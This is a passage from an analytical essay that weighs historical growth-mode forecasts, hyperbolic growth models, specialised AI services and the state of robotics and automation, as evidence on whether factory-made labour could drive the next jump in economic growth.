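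These extrapolations give a date and a speed for the next jump but no cause. Hanson relies on his argument that feedback loops are common and jumps are rare to identify the cause. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* roughly estimates that if thousands of factors affect growth, there are millions of possible loops, of which only about five have ever caused a jump. He treats labour from factories as an exception because growth theory already predicts that it would cause a jump of about the right size at about the right time.

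But the base rate counts against labour from factories too. Workers who build factories that build more workers are also a feedback loop, and before looking at the evidence, we have no more reason to expect the next jump from this loop than from the others. Hanson had argued this way himself. When Finney forwarded the 2004 essay, he pointed to another essay in which Hanson concluded from the slow effects of computers that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth. Finney wanted to know how Hanson reconciled the two.

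Hanson's 2004 essay contains a partial answer. He considered space colonies and new energy sources as possible causes of the next jump and found them too weak, because people spend only a small part of their income on land and energy. About 70% of world income pays for human labour. Labour from factories therefore belongs to a much smaller group than "all the loops one can imagine", and that group excludes tutorial videos and denser cities.

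But AI that does research also replaces labour, so it is in that group too. Its supporters can also point to growth models, including the estimates for software and chips that Trammell and Korinek cite. Those estimates may be wrong, but they are the kind of specific argument that Hanson asks for. The rarity of jumps is therefore a good reason to be sceptical of any proposed cause, but it doesn't help much in choosing between these two. Labour from factories may still be the better candidate, but only because the growth theory behind it needs fewer special assumptions.

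The count also depends on how broadly one defines a loop. Hanson lists writing, cities, printing presses, steam engines, electricity and assembly lines among the great innovations that did not raise the growth rate. But steam engines and assembly lines were part of the rise of industry, which did raise it, so they could count either as failed loops or as parts of a successful one. One could likewise treat machine workers and machine researchers as parts of one large loop, and then the base rate would not help predict which part comes first.

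### Does the match in timing and size add evidence?

Hanson writes that the explosion from manufactured labour is "scheduled to arrive roughly when prior trends led us to expect" a jump. This match is weak evidence for his pattern because both dates are vague. He uses the trend to place the jump somewhere in roughly the next century, and he assumes only that human-level machines will plausibly appear "in the next century or so". Suppose that someone who knew nothing about growth history would give human-level AI an even chance of arriving within the century. Even if Hanson's pattern guaranteed a jump in that century, an arrival on schedule, which is so far only a forecast, could at most double the odds that the pattern is real.

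The match is also not an independent check. In the 2004 essay, Hanson starts with the historical forecast, says it is hard to take seriously without some account of how it could happen, and then looks for a cause powerful enough to produce it. Any cause he chose this way was bound to fit roughly.

The match in size is weaker still. In May 2000, when the historical trend pointed to a new doubling time of about two weeks, Hanson cited his own growth model as showing that machine labour could bring the economy's doubling time down to "a year or so, or even much less". That model's main result was 18 months, almost forty times as long as the historical forecast. By 2004 Hanson thought that simple growth models could easily allow a month, a week or even less. If growth theory allows anything from a week to 18 months, almost any historical forecast of a jump will be consistent with it.

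### What a handful of transitions can show

The blog post mentions five transitions but describes five modes, which have only four transitions between them. Only two of those transitions, to farming and to industry, appear in the data on world output. One of the other modes is growth in the size of animal brains, which Hanson himself says isn't directly comparable with economic output. Another is growth in the length of genomes, which he says doubled every half billion years from about ten billion years ago. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so more than half of that growth mode would have had to happen somewhere else.

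The post's round numbers also fit Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles "every month or faster" less well than one might expect. The doubling times are 500 million years for genomes, 30 million for brains, 250,000 for foragers, 1,000 for farmers and 15 for industry. If the next speed-up matched one of the past four, the economy would double every eleven months, six weeks, three weeks or twelve weeks. Only the three-week doubling is as fast as Hanson forecasts.

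Hanson's "remarkably precise estimate" depends on the formula he chose. If the logarithms of the speed-ups are random draws from a bell curve, we can calculate a 95% range for the next one from this small sample. With the three-curve formula, the next doubling time could be anything from a few days to about two months. With the sum of four curves, the range runs from about three hours to more than 400 years, so the next mode might well be slower than the present one.

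Brian Holtz, commenting on LessWrong, doubts that two transitions in human history are enough to establish a law-like series. Ege Erdil replies that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, so any long-range forecast needs some model of how often growth changes. This is a reasonable defence of using past transitions to estimate how likely another one is. It doesn't help predict the cause of the next one, because the causes of the earlier transitions had very little in common.

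Liron Shapira's *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* raises a more basic objection by asking what rule allows Hanson to extrapolate from past eras. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity, we would work out how much energy it releases and what damage that does. The fact that major economic transitions have always taken much longer than a few minutes would be irrelevant. Shapira suspects that people can only tell whether a historical trend is relevant by first working out the causes, and by then they have less need of the trend.

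Hanson replied that Shapira complains about his estimates from historical trends without offering any other basis for estimating such rates. That is a fair answer to a critic who has no model, but for manufactured workers, the models and industrial data in the previous section provide another basis. Their assumptions about prices, wear and building times can be checked one at a time, so they deserve more weight where they give about a year and the trend gives two weeks.

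### Growth that speeds up all the time

Other researchers see no separate eras in the same history. They think growth has sped up more or less continuously as the economy became larger. Roodman describes this with the equation

growth rate = s·y^B

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite on some particular date. This is often called hyperbolic growth.

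Using figures since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means each doubling takes about 68% as long as the previous one. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next three would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years. Roodman's full model also includes random shocks, and its median date for infinite output is 2047. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had arrived at 2052, give or take ten years.

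Roodman takes the result to mean that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. It might grow far faster, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. He doesn't think output will become infinite, since that would break the laws of physics.

Dates like these have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. By 2020 population growth had slowed to about 1% a year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gets a date around 2100 by extrapolating from growth between AD 500 and 1000, but a date in the late twentieth century by extrapolating from growth between 1300 and 1950.

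Supporters of hyperbolic growth explain the slowdown with their theory of why growth sped up. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that larger populations produce more ideas, and that better technology supports larger populations. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* dates the end of this loop to about 1880. From then on, people had fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people. Growth has been roughly constant since about 1900.

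### Eras or continuous acceleration?

The data may be too poor to decide between the two readings. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed several sets of estimates and found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

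This is a problem for Hanson too. De Long's series uses the same population estimates as Kremer's for the period after 10,000 BC, so much of Hanson's farming era probably depends on the same paragraph. The evidence for his hunting era is even weaker, with only two population estimates for nearly two million years. The earlier estimate comes from geneticists who said only that they could not reject exponential growth, which is a much weaker claim than that growth was exponential.

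In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defends continuous acceleration. He thinks a series of three exponentials fits the data after 1500 badly, though these are the most reliable data and the series should fit better because it has many more parameters than continuous acceleration does. Garfinkel replies that a messy change from farming to industry need not look like a sum of two exponentials, and that even the figures after 1500 are partly guesswork. He also thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies grew in such different ways that separate eras are plausible. Farmers, for example, could accumulate buildings and draught animals, unlike nomadic foragers.

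In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman concedes part of this. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output being as high as it actually was in 1820, so he finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes. But he criticises Hanson, along with nearly everyone else in the field, for not specifying how the errors in their models behave. Without that, no one can rigorously say that one curve fits better than another, so Hanson's 1.7% and 10% are less decisive than they look.

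Hanson tried to test his model against archaeology in his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*. He says the model predicts smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, with no revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites finds that suggest gradual change, including signs of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they are as consistent with continuous acceleration as with Hanson's model. They also fit poorly with his own paper, which describes the transition to farming as sharp.

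Holden Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that the choice between the readings matters less than it seems, because both allow a huge acceleration this century. He sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but if they do, he accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. Roodman adds that a series of ever faster modes would lead to something like a singularity, since a mode in which the economy doubles in days could be followed by one in which it doubles in seconds.

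The hyperbolic reading gives a clearer reason than Hanson's to expect machine labour to cause the next jump. If the old loop stopped because output no longer produced more people, machines that replace people could restart it. In Coefficient Giving's version, more ideas lead to more output, which funds more AI systems, which produce more ideas. But the machines would have to do research as well as make goods. Karnofsky thinks full automation of research would be enough for explosive growth even if people still did some of the work of making goods. If he is right, the loop could restart before factories can make substitutes for most other workers.

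## Could machines replace most labour before there is human-level AI?

Factories can make substitutes for almost all workers only if machines can already do nearly all the cognitive work that people are paid for. Lawyers, engineers and accountants do mainly cognitive work, and even a plumber spends much of the day working out what is wrong and how to fix it. Labour from factories therefore seems to require something very close to human-level AI.

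Conversely, Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which take spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He doesn't think the machinery is the obstacle. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. So a capable mind can do useful work with crude hands. But the people in these examples had spent years moving their own bodies, which an AI trained on remote work would not have done.

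If Binder is right, replacing most labour and building human-level AI become possible at nearly the same time. AI researchers don't seem to think of them that way. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalls a survey that asked when most people would lose their jobs and when computers would be able to do almost everything. Respondents expected the job losses to be roughly twice as far away. Hanson finds this inconsistent, since firms would surely use computers that did everything more cheaply. Some delay for building machines and reorganising firms would be reasonable, but the researchers still expected the job losses to come after human-level AI.

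Machines would have to replace almost all workers while some cognitive work was still beyond any AI for labour from factories to come clearly before human-level AI. Many specialised systems might together do most jobs, even if none was general. Or machines might take over only the industries that make capital goods, which could be enough to start fast growth.

### Many specialised systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". He expects developers to build systems that each do a particular task, such as translating a document. A translation system might contain a lot of information about history and chemistry, but it would use this only to translate. Complex services would combine simpler ones, and some services would only coordinate others. Developers would keep adding services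 until the services covered practically everything people do.

A fixed collection of services would soon have gaps, because new tasks keep turning up. Drexler therefore proposes automating the development of services too. Some services would interpret a customer's request, suggest a design, build and test the new system, and monitor it in use. In his slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he writes that "automated service development is general intelligence". The finished products would not need to learn anything themselves. For example, a developer could pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, improve the driving system centrally and send the new version to every car.

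A complete collection of this kind would count as human-level AI, since nothing in the definition requires a single system. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) similarly argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would qualify as general intelligence, because human intelligence also consists mostly of brittle expertise in particular fields. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) uses the name "patchwork AGI" for a network of AI agents with complementary skills that pass work to one another through shared communication protocols. If the patchwork covers everything, labour from factories and human-level AI arrive together, one piece at a time.

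Machines could replace most labour before human-level AI only if a collection of AI systems covered almost all jobs but left some cognitive work that no AI could do. Hanson's view of intelligence suggests that this stage could last a long time. He told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. On this view, no single discovery would complete human-level AI. He compares the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code that spends 90% of its time running 100 of them. The other lines rarely run but are still necessary. If minds are like this, machines might do what people do most of the time long before they could do everything people do.

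In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI researcher Richard Ngo is broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system that can do nearly everything. Deep learning might keep succeeding wherever there is plenty of data without learning to reason generally. An AI trained on court documents could then imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do.

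But Ngo doubts that specialised services can do every kind of work, because many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts. To write his post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He can't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the post. Choosing and combining services for an unfamiliar task also seems to need a broad understanding of the world. And because people use much the same mental abilities for most tasks, it would probably be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a system that could pick up new tasks quickly, than to keep retraining separate services.

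This matters most for the last tasks to be automated. Suppose an insurance office uses separate systems to read claims, estimate repair costs, check for fraud and write letters. The remaining staff handle whatever doesn't fit, such as a claim for a boat that was also someone's home and sank during a legal dispute over who owned it. Next month's odd cases will be different, so training a system on this month's is of limited use. Drexler could reply that a development service would build whatever each case required. But to keep up, the service would have to understand new problems about as quickly and cheaply as an experienced clerk does, and it would then have the general ability that the specialised systems were supposed to make unnecessary.

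Cost is a problem even without unusual cases. *Distributional AGI Safety* notes that if agents remain expensive to deploy, the network of agents stays sparse and general intelligence takes longer to emerge from it. A firm that has to connect, check and update 500 narrow systems may find it cheaper to keep its employees.

AI development since 2019 has made the purely specialised route look less likely, because broad ability has come before the replacement of most workers. The same language model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code, and developers adapt it to particular jobs with extra training or just instructions. Ngo imagined narrow systems that could take over whole professions, but today's systems are much broader and still can't do most jobs from start to finish. Binder reported in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped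 writing their own code, but that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

### Two decades of job automation

Automation before language models was almost entirely specialised, so its record gives some idea of how far and how fast specialised machines spread. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) examined which job features went with high automation in the United States, and whether the pattern had changed. They used O*NET, a database in which people rate each job on many features, including how automated it is on a scale from one to five. They had 1,505 such reports on 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019.

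Scholl and Hanson found that 25 ordinary job features explained about 55% of the variation in how automated jobs were. Pay, employment and two published measures of how vulnerable jobs are to automation together explained about 15%, and they added little once the 25 features were included. The best single predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. The 25 features predicted automation equally well throughout the two decades, so there was no sign of a new kind of automation reaching new kinds of jobs. When a job became more automated, its pay and employment did not tend to change.

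The average automation rating didn't rise noticeably over the period, but the raters' standards may have drifted, which would make this weaker evidence. A rater might have given a bookkeeping job a three in 1999 because the bookkeeper used a spreadsheet. By 2019 software might have done twice as much of the work, but the job could still get a three if that had become normal. Hanson's post *Automation* quotes the paper's warning that automation may have increased greatly if standards did drift. The finding about which jobs get automated is more reliable, because a general drift in standards would affect all jobs alike.

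Jobs did acquire more of the features that go with automation, enough to raise their expected automation rating by about a third of a standard deviation. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson suggests that this happened because neighbouring tasks had become automated. For example, when a warehouse installs conveyor belts, its packers' work becomes more repetitive and the belt sets their pace, which makes the work easier to automate. Specialised machines can therefore spread without becoming more intelligent, because employers rearrange the work to suit them. In these data, though, the process was slow, and nothing suggests that it was close to covering most jobs.

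An article from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics also finds little support for a general acceleration of job losses in occupations that writers on automation had named as examples of jobs at risk. It follows employment in these occupations from 1999, with projections to 2029.

The only later measurement comes from a note dated 5 May 2025, in which Hanson says that, according to Scholl, five more years of data don't change the results much. Hanson gives no figures. The added years probably run to about 2024, but O*NET updates different jobs at different times, so many of the ratings must predate any serious use of language models at work. The study is good evidence that no automation revolution had begun by 2019, but it can't show whether one has begun since.

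### The industries that make capital goods

Growth might speed up even if machines don't replace most workers, because only some industries make the equipment, buildings and materials that a fast-growing economy reinvests. The table shows the largest sectors of the fastest-growing economy in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Sector | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
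|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | not listed | 1.4% |
| Data centres | not listed | 0.5% |

The first six sectors make up about 10% of output today and about 62% in the fast-growing economy. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, because prices would change a lot. But he concludes that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect the growth rate.

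If machines ran these industries and their suppliers while people did everything else, most people could keep their jobs, so this would fall well short of labour from factories. Physical output could still grow about as fast as Binder calculates, because it would not require more human workers. The next growth jump could therefore begin before labour from factories, and perhaps before human-level AI.

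However, Binder's calculation starts from human-level AI, so it can't show that anything less would be enough. The capital-goods industries also employ many people who do intellectual work. A machine-tool company, for example, needs people to design the tools, find suppliers, schedule production and work out why castings keep cracking. Binder divides each industry's labour into physical and intellectual work, and his model supplies computing power for both. He is right about babysitters, but lawyers are a less convincing example, because companies buy legal work as well as steel. His data centres spend about 45% of their revenue on inputs such as advertising, property and computer services, and he assumes that machines produce those too.

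The physical work varies a lot in how much intelligence it needs. Binder notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than any human arm for more than half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great expense. That expense can be worthwhile when an arm will weld the same car door a million times. Construction, the largest sector in the table, is much less repetitive. The ground differs from site to site, the weather changes, and the previous crew may have put a pipe in the wrong place.

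Builders could make more of each building in a factory, as some already do, and engineers could redesign other processes so that they no longer depend on human hands. Binder points out that production demands dexterity today because people designed it around human workers. For example, a drill can be built into a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to grip it. With changes like these, the capital-goods industries would need less advanced AI. The changes would help much less with breakdowns, which are hard to plan for, and a growing economy would have more machines to repair every year.

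NASA studied an extreme version of this idea in the summer of 1980 and published the results in 1982 as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. One design was a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes that would use lunar soil and sunlight to build a copy of itself in roughly a year. It relied on robots and computers well beyond those of 1980. The factory would have made more than 90% of what it needed, and Earth would have supplied the rest, mainly light but hard-to-make items such as electronics. If each copy needed five tonnes from Earth, a thousand factories copying themselves would need 5,000 tonnes one year and 10,000 the next. Even if the machines could make almost everything they needed, the remaining imports would eventually limit their growth unless the supply grew just as fast.

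### When one task in twenty still needs people

A task that machines can't do creates the same kind of gap, but here the displaced workers can help fill it. This is why Binder thinks production could grow twentyfold even if people still had to do one task in twenty. Suppose 100 workers are split evenly across twenty tasks, five to each, and machines take over nineteen of the tasks. As the number of machines grows, the 95 displaced workers gradually join the five on the last task. When all 100 are doing it, output is twenty times what it was, and the economy runs short of workers only at that point.

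The same reasoning works for other shares. If people still do one part in n of the work, output can grow n-fold.

| Work that still needs people | Possible growth in output | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 5 | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 1 task in 20 | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1 task in 100 | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 1,000-fold | 10.0 |

Each time engineers halve the human share, the economy can double once more. An economy that doubles every year would take four years and four months to grow twentyfold, and Binder thinks people will probably know how to automate the last tasks by then. This seems plausible at his pace, since the shortage of workers would raise the pay for those tasks and so the reward for automating them. If the economy doubled every month, engineers would have a little over four months to automate tasks that nobody had managed to automate before.

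If only the capital-goods industries are automated, there is a larger reserve of workers. Suppose these industries employ a tenth of the workforce and still need people for one task in twenty. They would then need only one in 200 of all workers to produce what they do today. Their output could grow 200-fold if everybody else joined them, but that would leave nobody for other work, such as teaching and nursing. Binder expects some movement like this. He thinks more people might go to work in factories while the first robots are still scarce.

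The example only works if the displaced workers can do the remaining task. If none of the 95 can learn it, output can't grow at all, however many machines there are. If one in ten can, the task will have 14 or 15 workers instead of five, and output can nearly triple, which is about one and a half doublings. After that, growth depends on how fast new people can be trained. A profession that expands by 5% a year takes 14 years to double, close to the doubling time of today's world economy.

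These figures assume that nothing can make up for a missing person, but often something can. For example, a manufacturer without enough inspectors could run more automated tests or build its products with larger safety margins. If machines could replace people in the last tasks as easily as the simple growth formula assumes, there would be no ceiling on output. With a fixed number of people whose work accounts for 5% of output, each doubling of everything else would still raise output by 93%, as in the earlier example of land and minerals. Most real tasks probably lie between these extremes.

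Which tasks are left also matters a great deal. If they are mostly manual, AI can help people move into them, as in the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion. Someone who has never repaired a pump might manage it by following an AI's instructions. But if machines replace most labour before human-level AI, some of the remaining tasks must be cognitive ones that no AI can do. An AI can't talk a beginner through a judgement it can't make, and few people may be able to make it. Binder's calculation is therefore least reliable in the case where labour from factories would come first.

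A few such people might still be enough if their work doesn't have to grow with output. An economy could keep doubling with the same small group of designers, because one engineer's design can serve a thousand factories. But if a person had to diagnose every serious breakdown, doubling the number of factories would require about twice as many troubleshooters, because there would be about twice as many breakdowns.

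## Is physical work being automated later than office work?

Labour from factories needs machines that can do both manual and desk work, so it can't arrive until both can be automated. Binder expects this to become possible for both at about the same time. Davidson and Hadshar expect manual work to take longer.

### Why manual work might come last

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known reason to expect physical work to be automated later. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, while abstract reasoning is very recent. Reasoning may seem hard only because people are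 not very good at it, while picking up a cup seems easy because the brain does the difficult part without our noticing.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, had predicted this order more than twenty years earlier. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), he expected machines to take over thinking and the handling of symbols before they could match the way workers use their eyes, brains and hands together. The book is famous for another forecast, which was badly wrong, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon also saw that engineers could get round the difficulty of physical work by simplifying a machine's surroundings instead of making the machine more flexible. A road does this for a wheeled vehicle, and an assembly line does it for a robot arm.

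Much physical work was automated first, in places arranged for machines. Robot arms were welding car bodies decades before computers could write a competent business letter. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, and firms installed 542,000 that year. Moravec's paradox applies mainly to the rest of physical work, where the objects vary and the surroundings haven't been arranged for machines.

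Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons why physical work should be harder to automate than cognitive work. First, cognitive tasks are less varied, especially in important fields such as AI research. Second, there is far more data on how people do cognitive tasks, from documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Third, cognitive tasks are entirely virtual, so automating them avoids the complications of the real world.

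The first reason is more convincing for AI research than for office work in general, which ranges from tax law to costume design. The other two are stronger. A developer can run a million attempts at a programming problem in parallel and check most of the answers automatically. A robot learning to load a dishwasher needs a real dishwasher, takes a minute or more per attempt and sometimes breaks a plate.

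Davidson and Hadshar also think robots improve more slowly than AI. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. At these rates, over four years AI would become at least 64 times cheaper to run at a given level of ability, while robots would improve by a factor of 2 to 16. The estimate for robots is little more than a guess, though, and cheaper machines can't necessarily do more jobs.

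### Could an AI that does remote work run a robot?

Binder claims that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. In support, he points out that the methods behind language models are already carrying over to robots. Language models can run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Developers also train AI on recordings of people operating machines remotely, and the resulting systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

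Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job. Some companies already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think*. An AI that could do every remote job could do this one, which makes Binder's claim almost true by definition. But operating robots might be one of the last remote jobs that AI learns. In that case, AI could do nearly all office work for years before it met Binder's condition, and manual work would still be automated later than office work.

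More useful evidence would come from an AI that learned to do office work and could then control a robot without special training. The Hindustan Times article describes one example. OpenAI did not design its language model Astra to interact with the physical world, but Astra can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when somebody connects it to a robot arm and gives it video from the robot's point of view. This supports Binder, but painting is a forgiving task because the arm can move slowly and a misplaced stroke doesn't damage anything.

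Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks the main obstacle is a lack of data. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. No comparable dataset exists for robots. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* says the world has about 500,000 hours, or 57 years, of usable data from real robots, while a basic general-purpose model typically needs tens of millions of hours.

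Many working robots could close that gap quickly. If 10,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record ten million hours of data in 50 days. But nobody will buy that many robots until they are useful, and they need the data to become useful. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for some paid jobs now, so that they collect data as they work. He gives Waymo's driverless taxis as an example.

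The hours of data also have to vary. A robot that loads the same part ten thousand times learns little about folding a shirt. Asimov, a San Francisco company, collects data through a cleaning business that sends a cleaner wearing sensors into homes. According to Hindustan Times, the first three-hour visit to a home is free, but later visits start at $10 an hour because recording the same home again is worth less to the company.

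Robots can practise without limit in simulation, but only in situations that somebody has thought to simulate. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at Nvidia, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can perform an impressive routine and then fall over an unexpected kerb, because it has only learned to repeat the movements. Developers are now training robots in more realistic simulations called world models, which generate whole scenes from recorded data. World models still do poorly on situations unlike any in the recordings.

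In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argues that much of the data companies collect to train robots lacks essential information about touch. He criticises the plan to teach robots with videos of people at work, because a video doesn't record what a person feels through the about 17,000 touch receptors in each hand. Brooks points out that AI learned to recognise speech and images only after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and prepare sound and pictures, and that there has been no such effort for touch.

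Others also doubt that robot hands are ready. Ludovic Righetti of New York University told Hindustan Times that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but lack the sensitivity of human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, thinks humanoid robots will mostly be used for entertainment until their hands match human ones, according to Antena 3's summary of a Bloomberg report. LinkerBot sells robot hands, so Zhou has a commercial interest in this view, but even the best robot hands still have trouble tying shoelaces and handling keys.

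Binder's example of amputees who work with split hooks is better evidence that crude hands can be useful than that touch doesn't matter. Users of cable-operated hooks can feel the cable's pull through the harness, and many also have a natural hand to help with the difficult parts.

One way to tell whether hardware or software is limiting a robot is to have a skilled person operate it. If the person can do a job that the robot's own software can't, the hardware is good enough for that job and the software is the limit. Experience at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, fits the software explanation. When humanoid robots first arrived there, they couldn't hold the parts steadily. City News Service reports that about 15,000 practice grasps, with repeated changes to the grip force and the control software, solved the problem.

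The newest robot software has similar limits. Many developers now use robot foundation models, which learn from very large datasets before adapting to particular tasks. According to Epoch AI, the main bottleneck is transfer to new tasks and settings, because most demonstrations show robots with extra training for one task in one place. City News Service's *Why Humanoid Robots Are Still More About Showmanship Than Productivity* reports that success rates drop sharply when objects or surroundings change. Industry executives quoted in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) say that robots struggle with tasks that require intuition or a departure from the programmed routine.

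These are mostly failures of learning and control, so Binder seems largely right that hardware isn't the main obstacle. But many of these robot models already build on AI that learned from huge amounts of text and images, and they still need extra training for each new job. General knowledge has helped robots, and it may become enough by itself as the underlying models improve, as the Astra example suggests. So far, though, there is little evidence that robots will become capable manual workers in the same year that AI masters office work.

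### What robots can do, and what it costs

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) tries to measure how much physical work today's robots can do. It defines a robot as any autonomous machine that senses and acts, which includes self-driving cars as well as humanoids. It finds that robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34% of all working hours. Three-quarters is surprisingly high given that physical work is expected to be automated last.

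Most automation of physical work depends on preparing the surroundings, as Simon expected. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that today's robots can't do about 26% of physical tasks, and can do about 50% only in places built for them, such as an assembly line. They can do the remaining 24% in less controlled places, such as tidy warehouses or public streets. Physical work takes up 46% of working hours, so this last group accounts for only about 11% of all work.

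A McKinsey Global Institute study found that current technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours if companies redesigned their work around it (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). AI agents account for 44% of hours and robots for 13%, according to Eagle Forum's *the replacements*. Anthropic's study finds that language models could affect about half of all work. Office work is ahead of physical work in both studies, but the size of its lead depends mostly on whether you count physical work that robots could do only in a rebuilt workplace.

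The jobs most exposed to robots mostly involve operating vehicles, such as taxis and lorries. Nurses and general repairers are much less exposed. Physical work is therefore unlikely to be automated all at once, and some of it may well be automated before the harder kinds of office work.

Cost is a much larger obstacle. Anthropic finds that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. Hand packing is one of the few exceptions. Robots for it cost $45,400 a year, compared with $49,000 for a worker, according to El Español. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, robots cost 3.8 to almost six times as much as people.

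If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, Anthropic calculates that robots will take 40 years to become competitive in 10% of tasks, by which time prices would have fallen by about 70%. But the average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers, fell by 72% in two years, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025. If the whole cost of using robots fell that fast, they would become competitive in those tasks in two years.

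The full cost of using a robot will probably fall more slowly than Unitree's prices. Part of Unitree's price drop may come from selling smaller models, such as its child-sized G1, which Binder prices at around $13,500. Customers also have to pay for installation, maintenance and changes to the workplace, and a cheap robot saves money only if it can do the job. Still, an assumed cost decline of 3% a year looks too slow for a product that has only just gone into mass production.

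Robots' abilities have also improved slowly. According to Anthropic, over the past 50 years robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do the year before. If this continued, the share of physical tasks that robots can't do would take 34 years to halve, from 26% to 13%. But nearly all of those 50 years came before robot foundation models existed.

### How many robots are at work?

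Market researchers disagree about how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. Two of the totals below come from dividing the shipments of AgiBot, the largest maker, by its market share.

| Market researcher | AgiBot's shipments | AgiBot's share | All humanoids shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 8,400 | 44% | about 19,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | 9,700 | 43.1% | about 22,500 |
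| IDC | not given | not given | nearly 25,000 |

Global Times reports the first two rows in separate articles, and the second comes from AgiBot citing Counterpoint. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* gives the IDC figure and reports that shipments rose 432% from a year earlier. The highest total is about 30% above the lowest, perhaps because the firms define a humanoid differently. All three totals are tiny compared with a human workforce of nearly four billion.

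Most of these robots aren't used for manual work. In City News Service's breakdown of about 22,000 shipments, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to data production and research, and about 19% to service and guidance. Less than 20%, or fewer than 4,400 robots, went to manufacturing and logistics. At that pace, factories and warehouses would receive fewer than 9,000 humanoids a year, about a sixtieth of the number of ordinary industrial robots installed in 2024. For the previous year, 2025, Zhou similarly estimates that only a few thousand of the 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide were actually working.

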